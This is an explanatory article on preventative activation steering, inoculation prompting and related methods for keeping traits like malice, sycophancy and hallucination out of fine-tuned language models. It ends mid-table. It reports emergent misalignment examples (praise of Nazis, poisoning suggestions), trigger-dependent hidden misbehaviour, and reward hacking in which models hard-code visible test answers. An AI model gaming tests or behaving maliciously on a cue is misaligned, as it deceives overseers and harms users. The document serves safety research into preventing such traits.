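# Preventative activation steering and other ways of absorbing unwanted training updates

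## How training teaches unwanted traits, and three views of where they go

Preventative activation steering is a way to train a language model on flawed data while keeping an unwanted trait out of the finished model. A trait, or disposition, is a general tendency in a model's behaviour, such as malice or sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). During training, developers add a fixed vector to the model's internal activations to make it show the trait more strongly. They remove the vector when training ends, and the model then usually shows less of the trait than it would after ordinary training on the same data. Related methods use a prompt, a detachable set of weights, a label on the text, or a region of the network that developers later delete.

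Such methods are useful to developers because the same examples often teach a model both something useful and something harmful. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on arithmetic problems in which a user proposes an answer and the assistant praises it and works through the solution. The user was always right. The model practised arithmetic, but it also learned to agree with users who were wrong. Discarding the examples would have removed the arithmetic practice too.

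### What training changes

A language model is a large neural network that takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its output depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. The loss measures how badly the model's predictions fit the training text, and it is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training by gradient descent repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, across many examples. This procedure cannot separate what the developer meant to teach from anything else in the data that lowers the loss.

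Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples of a task or style of answering. Much fine-tuning leaves the original weights frozen and trains only a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model. Anyone who has the model can remove the adapter.

While a model processes a prompt, its weights stay fixed, but it computes a new vector of numbers, called an activation, at each layer for each token. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, each layer reads from a running activation called the residual stream and adds its own result to it. Some directions in that stream are associated with recognisable traits. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) identified one in OpenAI's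 GPT-4o and named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the activations made the ordinary model give malicious answers, and subtracting it in models that already gave such answers suppressed those answers. A vector used in this way is called a steering vector. A common way to make one is to average the activations over responses that show a trait, then subtract the average over responses that show its opposite. The result is called a persona vector.

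The loss has a gradient with respect to activations as well as weights. The activation gradient points in the direction that would increase the loss fastest, so gradient descent pushes activations in the opposite direction. If that push points along a trait's persona vector, training is strengthening the trait.

### The insecure-code result

In February 2025, Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and colleagues showed how far a trait can spread from a narrow set of examples. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the experiment. The researchers collected 6,000 coding requests, such as one for a function that copies a file, and paired each with an answer containing a security flaw. Nothing in the data marked the code as insecure, and the users in the examples had not asked for flawed code. The team then fine-tuned several models on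 these examples, including GPT-4o, which then powered most versions of ChatGPT.

As expected, the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code. When asked, it rated the security of its own code at 15 on a scale from 1 to 100, and its alignment (its fit with human values) at 40 out of 100. It refused a request for a napalm recipe, but in response to harmless questions it praised the Nazis and recommended electrocution as a cure for boredom. It suggested muffins laced with antifreeze to a user tired of her husband, and its philosophical thoughts included the enslavement of humans by AI. The training data contained nothing like these answers. Betley and colleagues used the term emergent misalignment for broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad data.

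Even that model gave misaligned answers only some of the time. Quanta Magazine reports a rate of 20% on a selection of questions and 5.9% on a larger group, while GPT-4o without the insecure code almost never gave one. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the team chose the eight questions behind the 20% figure after seeing the answers, because they showed interesting behaviour. The team fixed the 48 questions behind the 5.9% figure in advance, so that figure is the better guide to how often the model misbehaves.

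*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets that help to locate the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests, so that the user openly asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching a class. Neither produced broad misalignment on the original tests. The second control is more instructive because the model learned to write the same flawed code and only the requests differed. Betley and colleagues reasoned that insecure code signals bad intent in the assistant when it is slipped to an unsuspecting user, but not when the user asked for it.

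Later experiments found the same effect with other kinds of data. Wang and colleagues wrote obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to questions in eight fields, from health and law to car maintenance. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, more so than insecure code did, and the subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than the obviously wrong ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned on bad car advice proposed robbing a bank. Correct answers in the same fields did not cause misalignment. The researchers got a similar result with reinforcement learning, where the model receives a score for each answer instead of a text to imitate.

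Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute said in Science Media Centre's *"Bad behaviour" begets "bad behaviour" in AI* that fine-tuning on secure code and other harmless data practically never leads to unintended behaviour. But *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports some misalignment from training on harmless but odd tastes, such as a stated fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

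It is less settled how general the insecure-code effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Three others showed it in one of two training runs. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell after fine-tuning on insecure code in all four large model families it covers (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5). The training data matter a great deal, as well as model size. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen3 gave no misaligned answers after training on insecure code, but about 42% of its answers were misaligned after training on bad medical data.

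They also found that the misalignment appeared late in training, after their models had acquired on average 93% of the coding skill, so stopping early avoided much of it. In two of the seven affected runs, however, stopping in time meant keeping only 75% or 87% of the skill. The skill and the misalignment were also harder to separate when the training data was closer to the bad behaviour, as with medical advice. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment after training, as far as their tests could detect, with about 200 harmless examples. Dubiński and colleagues later found that even 10,000 such examples can leave some misalignment on prompts that resemble the original coding data.

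Researchers still disagree about why narrow data have such broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) sorts the explanations into three groups: fine-tuning strengthens a malicious persona already in the model, the model picks up on the intent that the data imply, or the training process itself is the cause. Each explanation is based on a different mix of models, data and training settings, so researchers have not been able to test them against each other.

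### Five methods and three views

The methods that let training on flawed data go ahead differ mainly in what they add to it.

- Preventative steering adds a trait's persona vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, write the altered activation as h + εv, where h is the original activation, v the vector and ε the steering strength.
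- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the trait, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to the training examples and leaves it out when the model goes into use.
- An inoculation adapter, the proposal of Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, is a LoRA adapter that already shows the trait; developers attach it frozen while a second adapter learns the task, and then discard it.
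- Conditional training puts a control token in front of each text to mark it as good or bad, and afterwards generates with the good marker.
- Gradient routing, from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, masks gradients so that chosen data update only a chosen part of the network, which developers can then delete.

All five can produce a model that shows little of the trait on ordinary questions, but they may do so for different reasons. There are three views of what happens to the trait.

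**The trait is not learned, because developers supplied it from outside.** Gradient descent changes weights only to the extent that the model's predictions are wrong. If a vector, a prompt or an adapter already makes the model produce malicious text, malicious training examples leave little error to correct. Tan and colleagues say that an inoculation prompt makes the trait less surprising, which lowers the pressure to change the model in general. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) similarly explains that preventative steering makes it unnecessary for the model to shift along the trait's direction. As evidence for their own method, Riché and colleagues report that the loss at the start of task training is lower with the inoculation adapter attached.

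**The trait is learned but tied to a cue.** On this view, training writes the trait into the weights, along with a condition for showing it. The condition might be a control token, the inoculation prompt, or an incidental feature of the training data such as a code-like format. Conditional training deliberately aims for this outcome. For inoculation prompting it would be a problem, because a user might supply the cue by accident. Tan and colleagues raise the possibility that their models learned to show the trait in response to a trigger, because some test prompts still elicited it.

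**The trait is learned in a part of the network that can be deleted.** Training runs in full, and the developer chooses where in the network its effects are stored. Gradient routing is designed to do this. It is an open question whether other methods do something similar without being designed to, and Tan and colleagues suggest that their results may be related to the localisation that gradient routing produces.

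These views lead to different predictions. If the model never learned the trait, no prompt should draw more of it from the finished model than from the original one. If the trait is tied to a cue, the model should pass ordinary tests but show the trait when a prompt resembles the training data. If the trait is in a removable part, it should be present until that part is deleted and hard to restore afterward. The first view is the hardest to find evidence for, because nobody can try every prompt, and a search that finds nothing may have missed the cue.

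### A toy example

Some arithmetic makes the three views easier to compare. It is an illustration and not a finding about real models.

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and shows a trait with strength w + s, where s is the amount developers add with a vector, a prompt or an adapter. The training examples show the trait at strength 1. Let the loss be (w + s − 1)²/2, so its gradient with respect to w is w + s − 1. Gradient descent raises w when the trait is weaker than in the data, lowers w when it is stronger, and stops at w = 1 − s. After training, the developers remove s, and the model shows the trait with strength w.

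| Supplied from outside (s) | Loss at the start, from w = 0 | w at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | −2 |

With s = 0, this is ordinary training, and the model learns the full trait. With s = 1, the outside supply matches the data, so there is no error and w does not change. With s = 2, the model at first shows twice as much of the trait as the data do. Training then lowers w to −1, so the model shows the opposite of the trait once the outside supply is removed.

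The starting loss falls and then rises again as s grows, so on its own it is a poor guide to where training will end. It is 0.5 at both s = 0 and s = 2, but training ends at 1 in the first case and at −1 in the second because the gradients have opposite signs. Grant and colleagues measured a similar fall and rise in a real model's loss as they increased the steering strength.

The same rule can remove a trait a model already has. If w starts at 1 and s = 1, the total is 2 but the data show 1, so training lowers w to 0. Grant and colleagues found that preventative steering could substantially reduce an existing "evil" trait, while inoculation prompting reduced it only modestly. A single quantity s evidently cannot fully represent both methods.

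Wichers and colleagues published a formula of nearly this form. The change in a trait from training, measured without the inoculation prompt, equals k × (the level that the training data reward − the level that the prompt already draws from the untrained model). The factor k is the share of the learning that carries over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it. The toy example sets k to 1. In a small test on GPT-4.1 mini, k was close to 1 for most of 32 combinations of trait, training data and prompt. In one case, the prompt drew out more of a trait than the data contained, and training then lowered it, as in the toy example at s = 2. They present the formula as a sketch that will not predict every result accurately.

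**With a cue.** Suppose nothing comes from outside, and the model has a second weight, u, that acts only when the prompt contains some cue. The strength of the trait is w + u with the cue and w without it. If every training example contains the cue, the two weights receive identical gradients, so if both start at zero, each ends at 0.5. The trait then appears at half strength even when the cue is absent.

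Adding clean examples, which lack the cue and show none of the trait, pushes w down, and u rises to compensate on the examples that have the cue. Both kinds of example fit only when w = 0 and u = 1. The trait then doesn't appear in tests without the cue, just as it didn't after training with s = 1, but it appears at full strength when a prompt includes the cue. Dubiński and colleagues saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful chat. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when an added instruction made it answer inside a code-like template.

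An inoculation prompt can both supply the trait and act as a cue. Suppose it supplies only 0.6 of the trait. Training splits the missing 0.4 equally between w and u, so the trained model shows 0.2 of the trait without the prompt and 1 with it. The original model would already have shown 0.6 with that prompt, so the trait's return with the prompt is weak evidence of a learned cue until someone has tested the original model with the same prompt.

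**With a removable part.** Finally, the trait can have strength a + b, where a is the contribution of a part of the network that developers intend to delete and b is the contribution of the rest. Both start at zero, and each training step changes a weight by half its gradient. The first example is labelled as showing the trait, so the developers can mask the gradient to change only a, which rises to 0.5. The second example also shows the trait but has no label, so it updates both parts. The remaining error is 0.5, so each part gains 0.25, which gives a = 0.75 and b = 0.25. Deleting the removable part leaves the trait with strength 0.25.

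The alternative to routing is to discard the labelled example and train an ordinary model on the rest. That model ends with the trait at 1 after training to convergence on the unlabelled bad example. Part of routing's advantage comes from deleting a. If the developers had skipped the labelled step and trained both parts on the unlabelled example, a and b would each have reached 0.5, and deleting a would have left 0.5. The labelled step halves this to 0.25, because a already accounts for some of the trait when the unlabelled example arrives, so b has less error to correct. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption, and it is their reason for routing bad data instead of filtering it when the labels are incomplete. In the toy example, absorption depends on the order of the examples. If the unlabelled example comes first, both parts go to 0.5, no error is left for the labelled example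 to correct, and deleting a leaves half the trait.

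## Supplying the trait as a steering vector

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced preventative steering in 2025, in a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme. They reason that a model can lower its loss on flawed data in two ways. When trained on insecure code, for example, it can learn the narrow behaviour of writing code with vulnerabilities, or the broad trait of being an assistant that deceives its users. If a vector already supplies the broad trait during training, the weights have only the narrow behaviour left to learn.

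According to The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors like sycophancy*, Anthropic loosely compared the procedure to a vaccine because a controlled dose of "evil" during training makes the model more resilient to evil training data.

### Making the vector and training with it

Grant and colleagues describe each step for an "evil" vector in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with 28 layers.

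1. The model answers each of a set of questions twice. For one answer, a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation) tells it that it is an evil assistant and adds one of five descriptions of evil behaviour. For the other, the system prompt tells it that it is a helpful assistant.
2. A second language model acts as a judge and scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. The researchers keep a pair only if the evil answer scores at least 50 and the helpful one scores below 50. This removes cases where the model ignored the instruction.
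3. They record the activations at every layer while the model processes each remaining answer, and average them over the tokens of the answer, leaving out the prompt.
4. They average again over all the answers of each kind, and subtract one mean from the other.

For layer ℓ, the result is

v_ℓ = (mean activation over evil answers) − (mean activation over helpful answers).

Both sets of answers respond to the same questions, so what the activations encode about a question's subject should largely cancel out, leaving mostly the difference in manner. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues used five pairs of prompts and 20 questions, which gave 200 answers per trait.

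This produces one vector for each layer, and researchers usually use only one of them. Chen and colleagues tested every fourth layer to find the best one. In Qwen2.5-7B they chose layer 20 for most traits and layer 16 for hallucination (making up information), and in Llama-3.1-8B they chose layer 16 for every trait. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, steered a 48-layer Qwen model at layers 34 and 27, the same relative depths as in Qwen2.5-7B. They did not search for better layers, and they warn that this may have weakened their results for that model.

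During fine-tuning, the activation at the chosen layer becomes

h̃_ℓ = h_ℓ + εv_ℓ

at every token, in the prompt as well as the answer. Later layers receive h̃_ℓ in place of h_ℓ. The vector and the model's original weights stay fixed, so gradient descent can respond to the vector only by changing the LoRA adapter. Grant and colleagues used a steering strength of ε = 2 in their main runs and trained for three passes over 4,681 malicious conversations, which took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor. They then removed the vector and kept the adapter.

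There is no standard steering strength. Tang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 3, and Riché and colleagues used 1 and 5. A stronger vector suppresses more of the trait, but it can also stop the model from learning harmless habits from the same data. Strengths are hard to compare between studies because some researchers steer at every layer. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so the same strength has a larger total effect than it would at a single layer.

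### Why developers add the trait during training

Subtracting the trait during training, instead of adding it, would backfire. In the toy example, training stops at w = 1 − s. With s = −1, the model would start further from the data than in ordinary training. Gradient descent would close the gap by raising w to 2, and the finished model would show twice as much of the trait as the data do.

Subtracting the persona vector works only after training. Developers can fine-tune the model normally and then subtract the vector whenever the model generates text, which is called inference-time steering. In the toy example this gives the same result as preventative steering, since 1 − 1 = 0. In a real network the two methods differ, because a persona vector contains more than the trait. Izawa and colleagues point out that the residual stream combines the output of all earlier layers, so steering there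 may also amplify material unrelated to the trait. With inference-time steering, this affects every answer the model gives. Preventative steering removes the vector once training ends, so the vector can cause damage only through its influence on training.

The damage from inference-time steering can be easy to miss. Izawa and colleagues found that strong steering made answers incoherent but changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by at most 0.5% for every trait except hallucination.

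### Evidence that fine-tuning often learns a vector

Chen and colleagues' argument is strongest if learning the broad lesson does much the same thing to a model as adding the vector. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) note in *Where is the Mind?* that a LoRA adapter can learn to add a constant vector b to the residual stream. If b = αv, where v is a persona vector and α is a number, fine-tuning and steering are the same operation.

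They also argue that the model must already be able to give malicious medical advice or name Hitler as an ideal dinner guest, because training on insecure code could not plausibly create those abilities. On their account, a persona vector is a "gateway" that makes the abilities accessible. If this is right, fine-tuning stores little more than whether to use them, and developers can control that from outside with a steering vector. Preventative steering could then keep out only the tendency to produce malicious text, because the ability to produce it would remain in the finished model.

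*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examined what adapters learn. The researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B to take the risky option in invented choices, without labelling either option as risky. The model could then report that it was inclined to take risks. They recorded the vectors that a single-layer adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all 40 vectors lay along a single line. A single steering vector, trained from scratch without the adapter, produced the same self-knowledge at least as well.

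*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with data that have no visible connection to the trait. The researchers told a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" copy of the model, fine-tuned only on those numbers, came to prefer cats too. Training had shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction as the instruction had shifted the teacher's. Resetting the student's activations along that direction to the original model's values removed more than half of the preference.

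These results support the idea that a vector can stand in for what training would have taught, but Blank and colleagues found that students learned the teacher's vector less reliably when training could change all the weights and not just an adapter. The vector may also match the data unusually well in some tests of preventative steering. For example, Grant and colleagues' malicious conversations were generated by Qwen2.5-7B itself when prompted to give evil answers. Blank and colleagues found that a steering vector lowers the loss most reliably on text from the model the vector came from, so the method might work less well on text from people or other models.

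A persona vector may also differ from the vector that training would have found for the trait. In another of Wang and Engels's tasks, Gemma learned which real city lay behind a code name such as "City 12345". The vectors it learned were very different from the one obtained by subtracting activations for the code name from activations for the real city, and repeating the training produced different vectors again. Preventative steering can still work, because a vector that produces the behaviour removes the error whichever vector training would otherwise have found. But the success of a persona vector is weak evidence of where a model trained without steering stores the trait.

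Even a constant vector can produce behaviour that depends on a cue. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained one to make Gemma choose the risky option only when the prompt contained a trigger. Although they added the same vector to every prompt, the model behaved correctly on almost all new examples similar to those used in training. The vector appears to have changed what the model's attention picked up from the prompt. So the trait could still depend on a cue even if fine-tuning learns a vector.

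Grant and colleagues tested that view more directly. If the evil vector worked only as a cue, with the model learning to be malicious when the vector is present, then any other vector should work equally well. They tried a random vector and a sycophancy vector, both the same size as the evil vector. After training, the models were still 98% and 95% as malicious as a model with no protection. The vector's content therefore matters, as expected if the vector supplies the trait. The evil vector may still act partly as a cue. Users cannot type a vector into a chat window, but researchers derive persona vectors from the effects of prompts, so a prompt that asks for malice would probably push the activations in a similar direction.

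### Teaching new facts without more hallucination

Chen's team then applied preventative steering to a more ordinary problem, which is that teaching a model new facts can make it hallucinate more. A model has no grounds to state a fact it has never seen, whether that fact is true or invented. Training on new facts can therefore teach it those facts or a general willingness to state things without good grounds.

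The team used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 facts about events after December 2023, which was after Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's training cutoff. Claude then turned each fact into 20 question-and-answer conversations with different wording. The team fine-tuned Qwen on all of these conversations, then asked it about each fact in wording that was not in the training data. To measure hallucination, they sampled ten answers to each of 20 other questions, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the 200 answers from 0 to 100. They also ran MMLU.

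The original model answered about 6% of the fact questions correctly, because it could guess some later events from earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 93% but also increased hallucination. The team then tried a range of steering strengths at every layer and found the strength at which each kind of steering returned hallucination to its original level of about 20.

| Condition | Steering strength | Hallucination score | Accuracy on new facts |
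|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | about 20 | about 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | none | higher than the original | 93% |
| Preventative steering | 1.25 | about 20 | 79% |
| Inference-time steering | 2.0 | about 20 | 37% |

Preventative steering kept about 84% of the improvement in accuracy, and inference-time steering kept about 36%. Inference-time steering also substantially lowered MMLU scores, while preventative steering left them almost unchanged.

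This result is expected if the argument about two lessons is right. The vector supplied the willingness to state unfamiliar things, and the model could still learn most of the facts. The two lessons were not fully separated, since accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. One possible reason is that a model needs some of this willingness to state a fact it has only recently learned, so once developers remove the vector, the model may know a fact but not state it. The experiment covers one model and one trait, and it tests only ordinary questions. It would not have detected whether the model had learned to hallucinate only in response to some cue that those questions lacked.

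### Training on data without the trait

Developers often do not know whether their data contain a trait, so the team also tested what happens when the vector is unnecessary. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on medical data with mistakes, on ordinary medical data and on answers the model had generated itself. Without steering, the ordinary and self-generated data did not make the model more malicious, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. With preventative steering, malice stayed at about zero, while sycophancy and hallucination fell from somewhat above zero to about zero. MMLU scores hardly changed.

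The team presented this as evidence that the method is safe to use on clean data. It also shows that the slogan "the weights need not move" is too simple. Training the model on its own answers does not push it to change its behaviour, so with these data the pressure to change comes from the vector. The model ended with less sycophancy and hallucination than it started with, so the weights must have moved against the vector.

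As in the toy example, if a vector supplies more of the trait than fitting the data requires, the model learns to counteract it. The vaccine comparison fits this case rather well, because a vaccine works by leaving a lasting change in the body.

MMLU is a narrow test of whether that change is harmless. For instance, it does not measure whether the model still refuses dangerous requests, and Tang and colleagues found that preventative steering can change the model's refusals while its MMLU score stays nearly constant.

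### The attention heads that produce a persona

A persona vector does not identify which parts of the network produce the trait. Izawa and colleagues looked for those parts in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (chronically helpless). They focused on attention heads, the many components in each layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one.

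They first computed persona vectors before and after each component of each layer. In Qwen, the vector's direction in the residual stream changed sharply after the attention heads of layer 20 and then stayed nearly constant through the last layer. In Llama, this happened at layer 14. They then scored each head by how much it contributed to the persona vector at that point. The same three heads scored highest for all six personas in Qwen, and another three did in Llama. Steering any one of these heads made the personas stronger.

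To test whether the heads were necessary, the researchers prompted Qwen to adopt a persona and set the output of high-scoring heads to zero, first in layer 20, then in layers 15 and 19. The persona weakened sharply, while coherence and MMLU scores held steady. Removing random heads had no such effect. But because the test removed heads in three layers, the three heads in layer 20 may not control personas by themselves. In two larger models, with 12 billion and 30 billion weights, such heads were spread over several layers.

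The experiments do not show that traits are stored in these heads or that deleting the heads would remove an unwanted trait, because every persona in them came from a prompt. Attention heads read earlier tokens, including the system prompt, so they may only be carrying the prompt's instruction to the rest of the network. A model that has learned malice through fine-tuning does not need such an instruction. Wang, Engels and colleagues put their adapters only in the other main component of a layer, the multilayer perceptron, and Gemma still learned to favour risk, so fine-tuning can create a disposition without changing the heads. The heads are also used for wanted personas, so deleting them would remove humour along with malice.

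### Training and steering at different depths

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on dangerous advice about medicine or extreme sports and measured how far the behaviour spread to other subjects, such as cooking and home repairs. They trained the whole model in some runs and only three consecutive layers in others.

They compared p_in, the share of unsafe answers on the subject of the training data, with p_out, the share on another subject. Across many training settings, the two rates followed

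Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + βΦ⁻¹(p_in),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β measures how strongly unsafe behaviour on the other subject rises with unsafe behaviour on the training subject. Changing the learning rate or the length of training moved models along the line without much changing its slope, so less spread generally meant less learning.

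The slope, β, depended on which layers could change. In models that learned bad medical advice, β for home repairs was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. If both rates began at 50% and the medical rate rose to 84%, these slopes would put the home-repair rate at about 74% and 64%, respectively. The slope was lower for the last three layers in all ten pairs of subjects and in 48 of 50 comparisons within individual models.

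Sycophancy, by contrast, spread almost completely to other subjects whether the researchers trained the first layers or the last. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy generalises more easily than unsafe advice, but did not establish why.

Mukherjee and colleagues then compared training with steering in Qwen2.5-14B. They made a vector for each layer from a model they had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, and added these vectors one at a time to the original model while it generated text. Steering produced the most unsafe answers at middle layers and few at early or late ones. The slope showed no consistent trend with depth. They conclude that the layer where steering best draws out a trait does not directly explain how the location of training affects the trait's spread.

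Models learned unsafe advice when only their first three layers could change, and also when only their last three could, so the behaviour has no single necessary location. The layer where steering works best is therefore weaker evidence of where a trait is stored. But what a model learns may depend on which layers are trained. Beckmann and Butlin argue that a persona vector has to act before the network has determined what kind of answer to give, which would explain why steering late has little effect. Training only the last layers may therefore teach the model something closer to the narrow task, such as how to give bad medical advice, without activating the general persona.

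The experiment did not test whether developers could remove the trait afterwards and keep the rest of what the model had learned. When only three layers have changed, restoring their old weights recovers the original model exactly, but it also erases everything useful the model learned from that training.

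## Supplying the trait as a prompt or an adapter

Preventative steering requires access to a model's activations. A developer can often draw out the same trait just by changing the training text to ask for it. Two teams developed this idea separately and published it in October 2025 under a shared name, inoculation prompting. Tan and colleagues ran most of their experiments on GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers submit training examples but gives them no access to the model's internals.

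### One training example, with and without the prompt

Tan's team took school-level maths problems with correct worked solutions and had GPT-4o translate the solutions into Spanish and put them in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on these answers picks up both habits, which are harmless, and carries them over to unrelated questions. The team wanted a model that used capitals but still answered in English, so they left the questions and answers unchanged and added one sentence before each one.

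| Training | What comes before the answer | Answer the model learns to give |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A question about how many clips Natalia sold in April and May | NATALIA VENDIÓ 48+24 = 72 CLIPS EN TOTAL |
| Inoculated | "You always speak in Spanish." and the same question | The same answer |

They then removed the sentence and gave the model 100 unrelated requests. GPT-4.1 almost never answered in Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. When the training prompt was "You always capitalize your responses." instead, it answered in Spanish without the capitals.

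The team repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B with 2,000 examples. When the test prompt asked for a helpful and concise assistant, the model inoculated against Spanish answered in capitalised English 75% of the time, and the model inoculated against capitals answered in ordinary Spanish 96% of the time. The model trained without inoculation almost never showed one habit without the other. When the test prompt left out the request to be concise, the figures for the inoculated models were 35% and 100%, so the first result depends a good deal on the prompt's wording. In GPT-4.1, inoculating against Spanish also reduced capitalisation, for reasons the team could not explain.

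Researchers can also add the prompt to only part of a dataset. When half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French, ordinary training produced a model that used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When the team added the Spanish prompt to only the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

Tan's team then studied emergent misalignment by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant." to three datasets that cause it: insecure code, answers that exploit a flawed scoring rule, and odd artistic tastes. Misaligned answers to unrelated questions became much rarer for all three. The models still wrote insecure code without the prompt, perhaps because the prompt described malice in general, so they still learned that specific habit from the training data.

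A more specific prompt worked better against a hidden trigger. The training data combined 6,000 insecure coding examples, each marked with a nonsense string, with 6,000 secure examples that lacked it. Ordinary training on this mixture produced a model that was misaligned only when the string appeared. A training prompt that described an assistant as evil "only when an unusual token is in the user prompt" largely prevented this, even though it did not name the string. The plain "malicious, evil assistant" prompt was much less effective.

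### Explaining away

The usual account of why inoculation works relies on a pattern of reasoning called explaining away. If an observation has two possible causes, finding out that one was present makes the other less likely. For example, wet grass is weaker evidence of rain if the sprinkler was on. Similarly, a malicious answer is weaker evidence of a malicious assistant if the prompt asked for malice.

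The effect can be large, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1% of assistants are malicious. When nobody asks for harm, a malicious assistant gives a harmful answer half the time, and any other assistant does so once in 1,000 answers. After one such harmful answer, the probability that the assistant is malicious rises from 1% to about 83%. If the prompt instead requests harm and every assistant complies half the time, the same answer leaves the probability at 1%.

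Gradient descent has a similar effect without performing this calculation. The loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Training pushes up the model's score for that token in proportion to 1 − p. If a malicious word has a probability of 0.01 without the prompt and 0.9 with it, the prompt lowers the loss from 4.6 to about 0.1, and 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.1. Training on that word then pushes the model much less to change in any way, including by becoming more malicious in general.

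If this account is right, a prompt should protect only if the model already associates it with the trait. Tan and colleagues tested this by creating an association for a prompt that had none. They first trained Qwen to answer in German when the prompt was "You are Alice." and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob." They then trained it on German answers only. When this second stage used a neutral prompt, the model began answering in German under the Bob prompt too. When it used "You are Alice.", the model kept answering in Spanish under the Bob prompt, because the Alice prompt already produced German. Without the first stage, the Alice prompt gave no such protection. A similar experiment with capital letters instead of German had a weaker result.

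Prompts against the insecure-code effect followed the same pattern. A prompt that described malice worked, as did one that described subtle errors in the assistant's code. A prompt of similar length and style that mentioned neither malice nor errors did not work.

In another of their experiments, GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favourite animal about 10% of the time before training, and 25% of the time after training on lists of numbers written by an owl-loving copy of itself. A training prompt about loving owls prevented the increase, but so did one about hating owls, while a prompt about loving birds did not. This is harder to explain, because a request to hate owls should not make a love of owls less surprising. The team suggests that the numbers had made the word "owl" more prominent to the model, and that any mention of owls in the prompt accounted for that. A prompt may therefore account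 for something other than the trait that researchers had in mind.

### Which prompts protect best

Wichers and colleagues studied a more practical problem, reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a test without doing the intended task. They fine-tuned Qwen 2 7B, a base model (one not trained to follow instructions), on short Python problems. Each problem came with one visible test, and every training answer just returned the value that test expected. They then gave the model new problems and checked its programs against the visible test and two hidden ones. A program that passed only the visible test counted as a reward hack.

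Inoculation added a request to the training prompt, such as one for code that would pass the visible test but fail on any other input. This reduced hacking and increased the share of correct programs. With two of the four prompts, the model solved more problems than it had before training, although the training data contained no honest solutions. It probably learned correct Python syntax and instruction-following from the dishonest ones. Four instructions unrelated to cheating, such as one forbidding C#, did much worse, so a difference between the training and test prompts does not by itself explain the result.

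*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) repeated this test on three newer models with 27 to 32 billion weights. After ordinary training on the hacked answers, Qwen3.6-27B cheated on 96.3% of new problems. After training with the same request for test-specific code and some clean examples mixed in, it cheated on 4.9%. The other two models' cheating rates fell from 98.5% to 5.3% and from 87.1% to 5.7%. The clean examples may account for part of the improvement.

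Wichers's team also looked for a way to choose a prompt without training a model with each candidate. Before training, they measured how much each prompt elicited the unwanted behaviour. They then correlated this with how well the prompt protected the model during training. A correlation of 1 would mean that elicitation predicted protection perfectly.

| Unwanted behaviour | Model | Correlation |
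|---|---|---|
| Rating restaurant reviews higher if they mention ambiance | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.90 |
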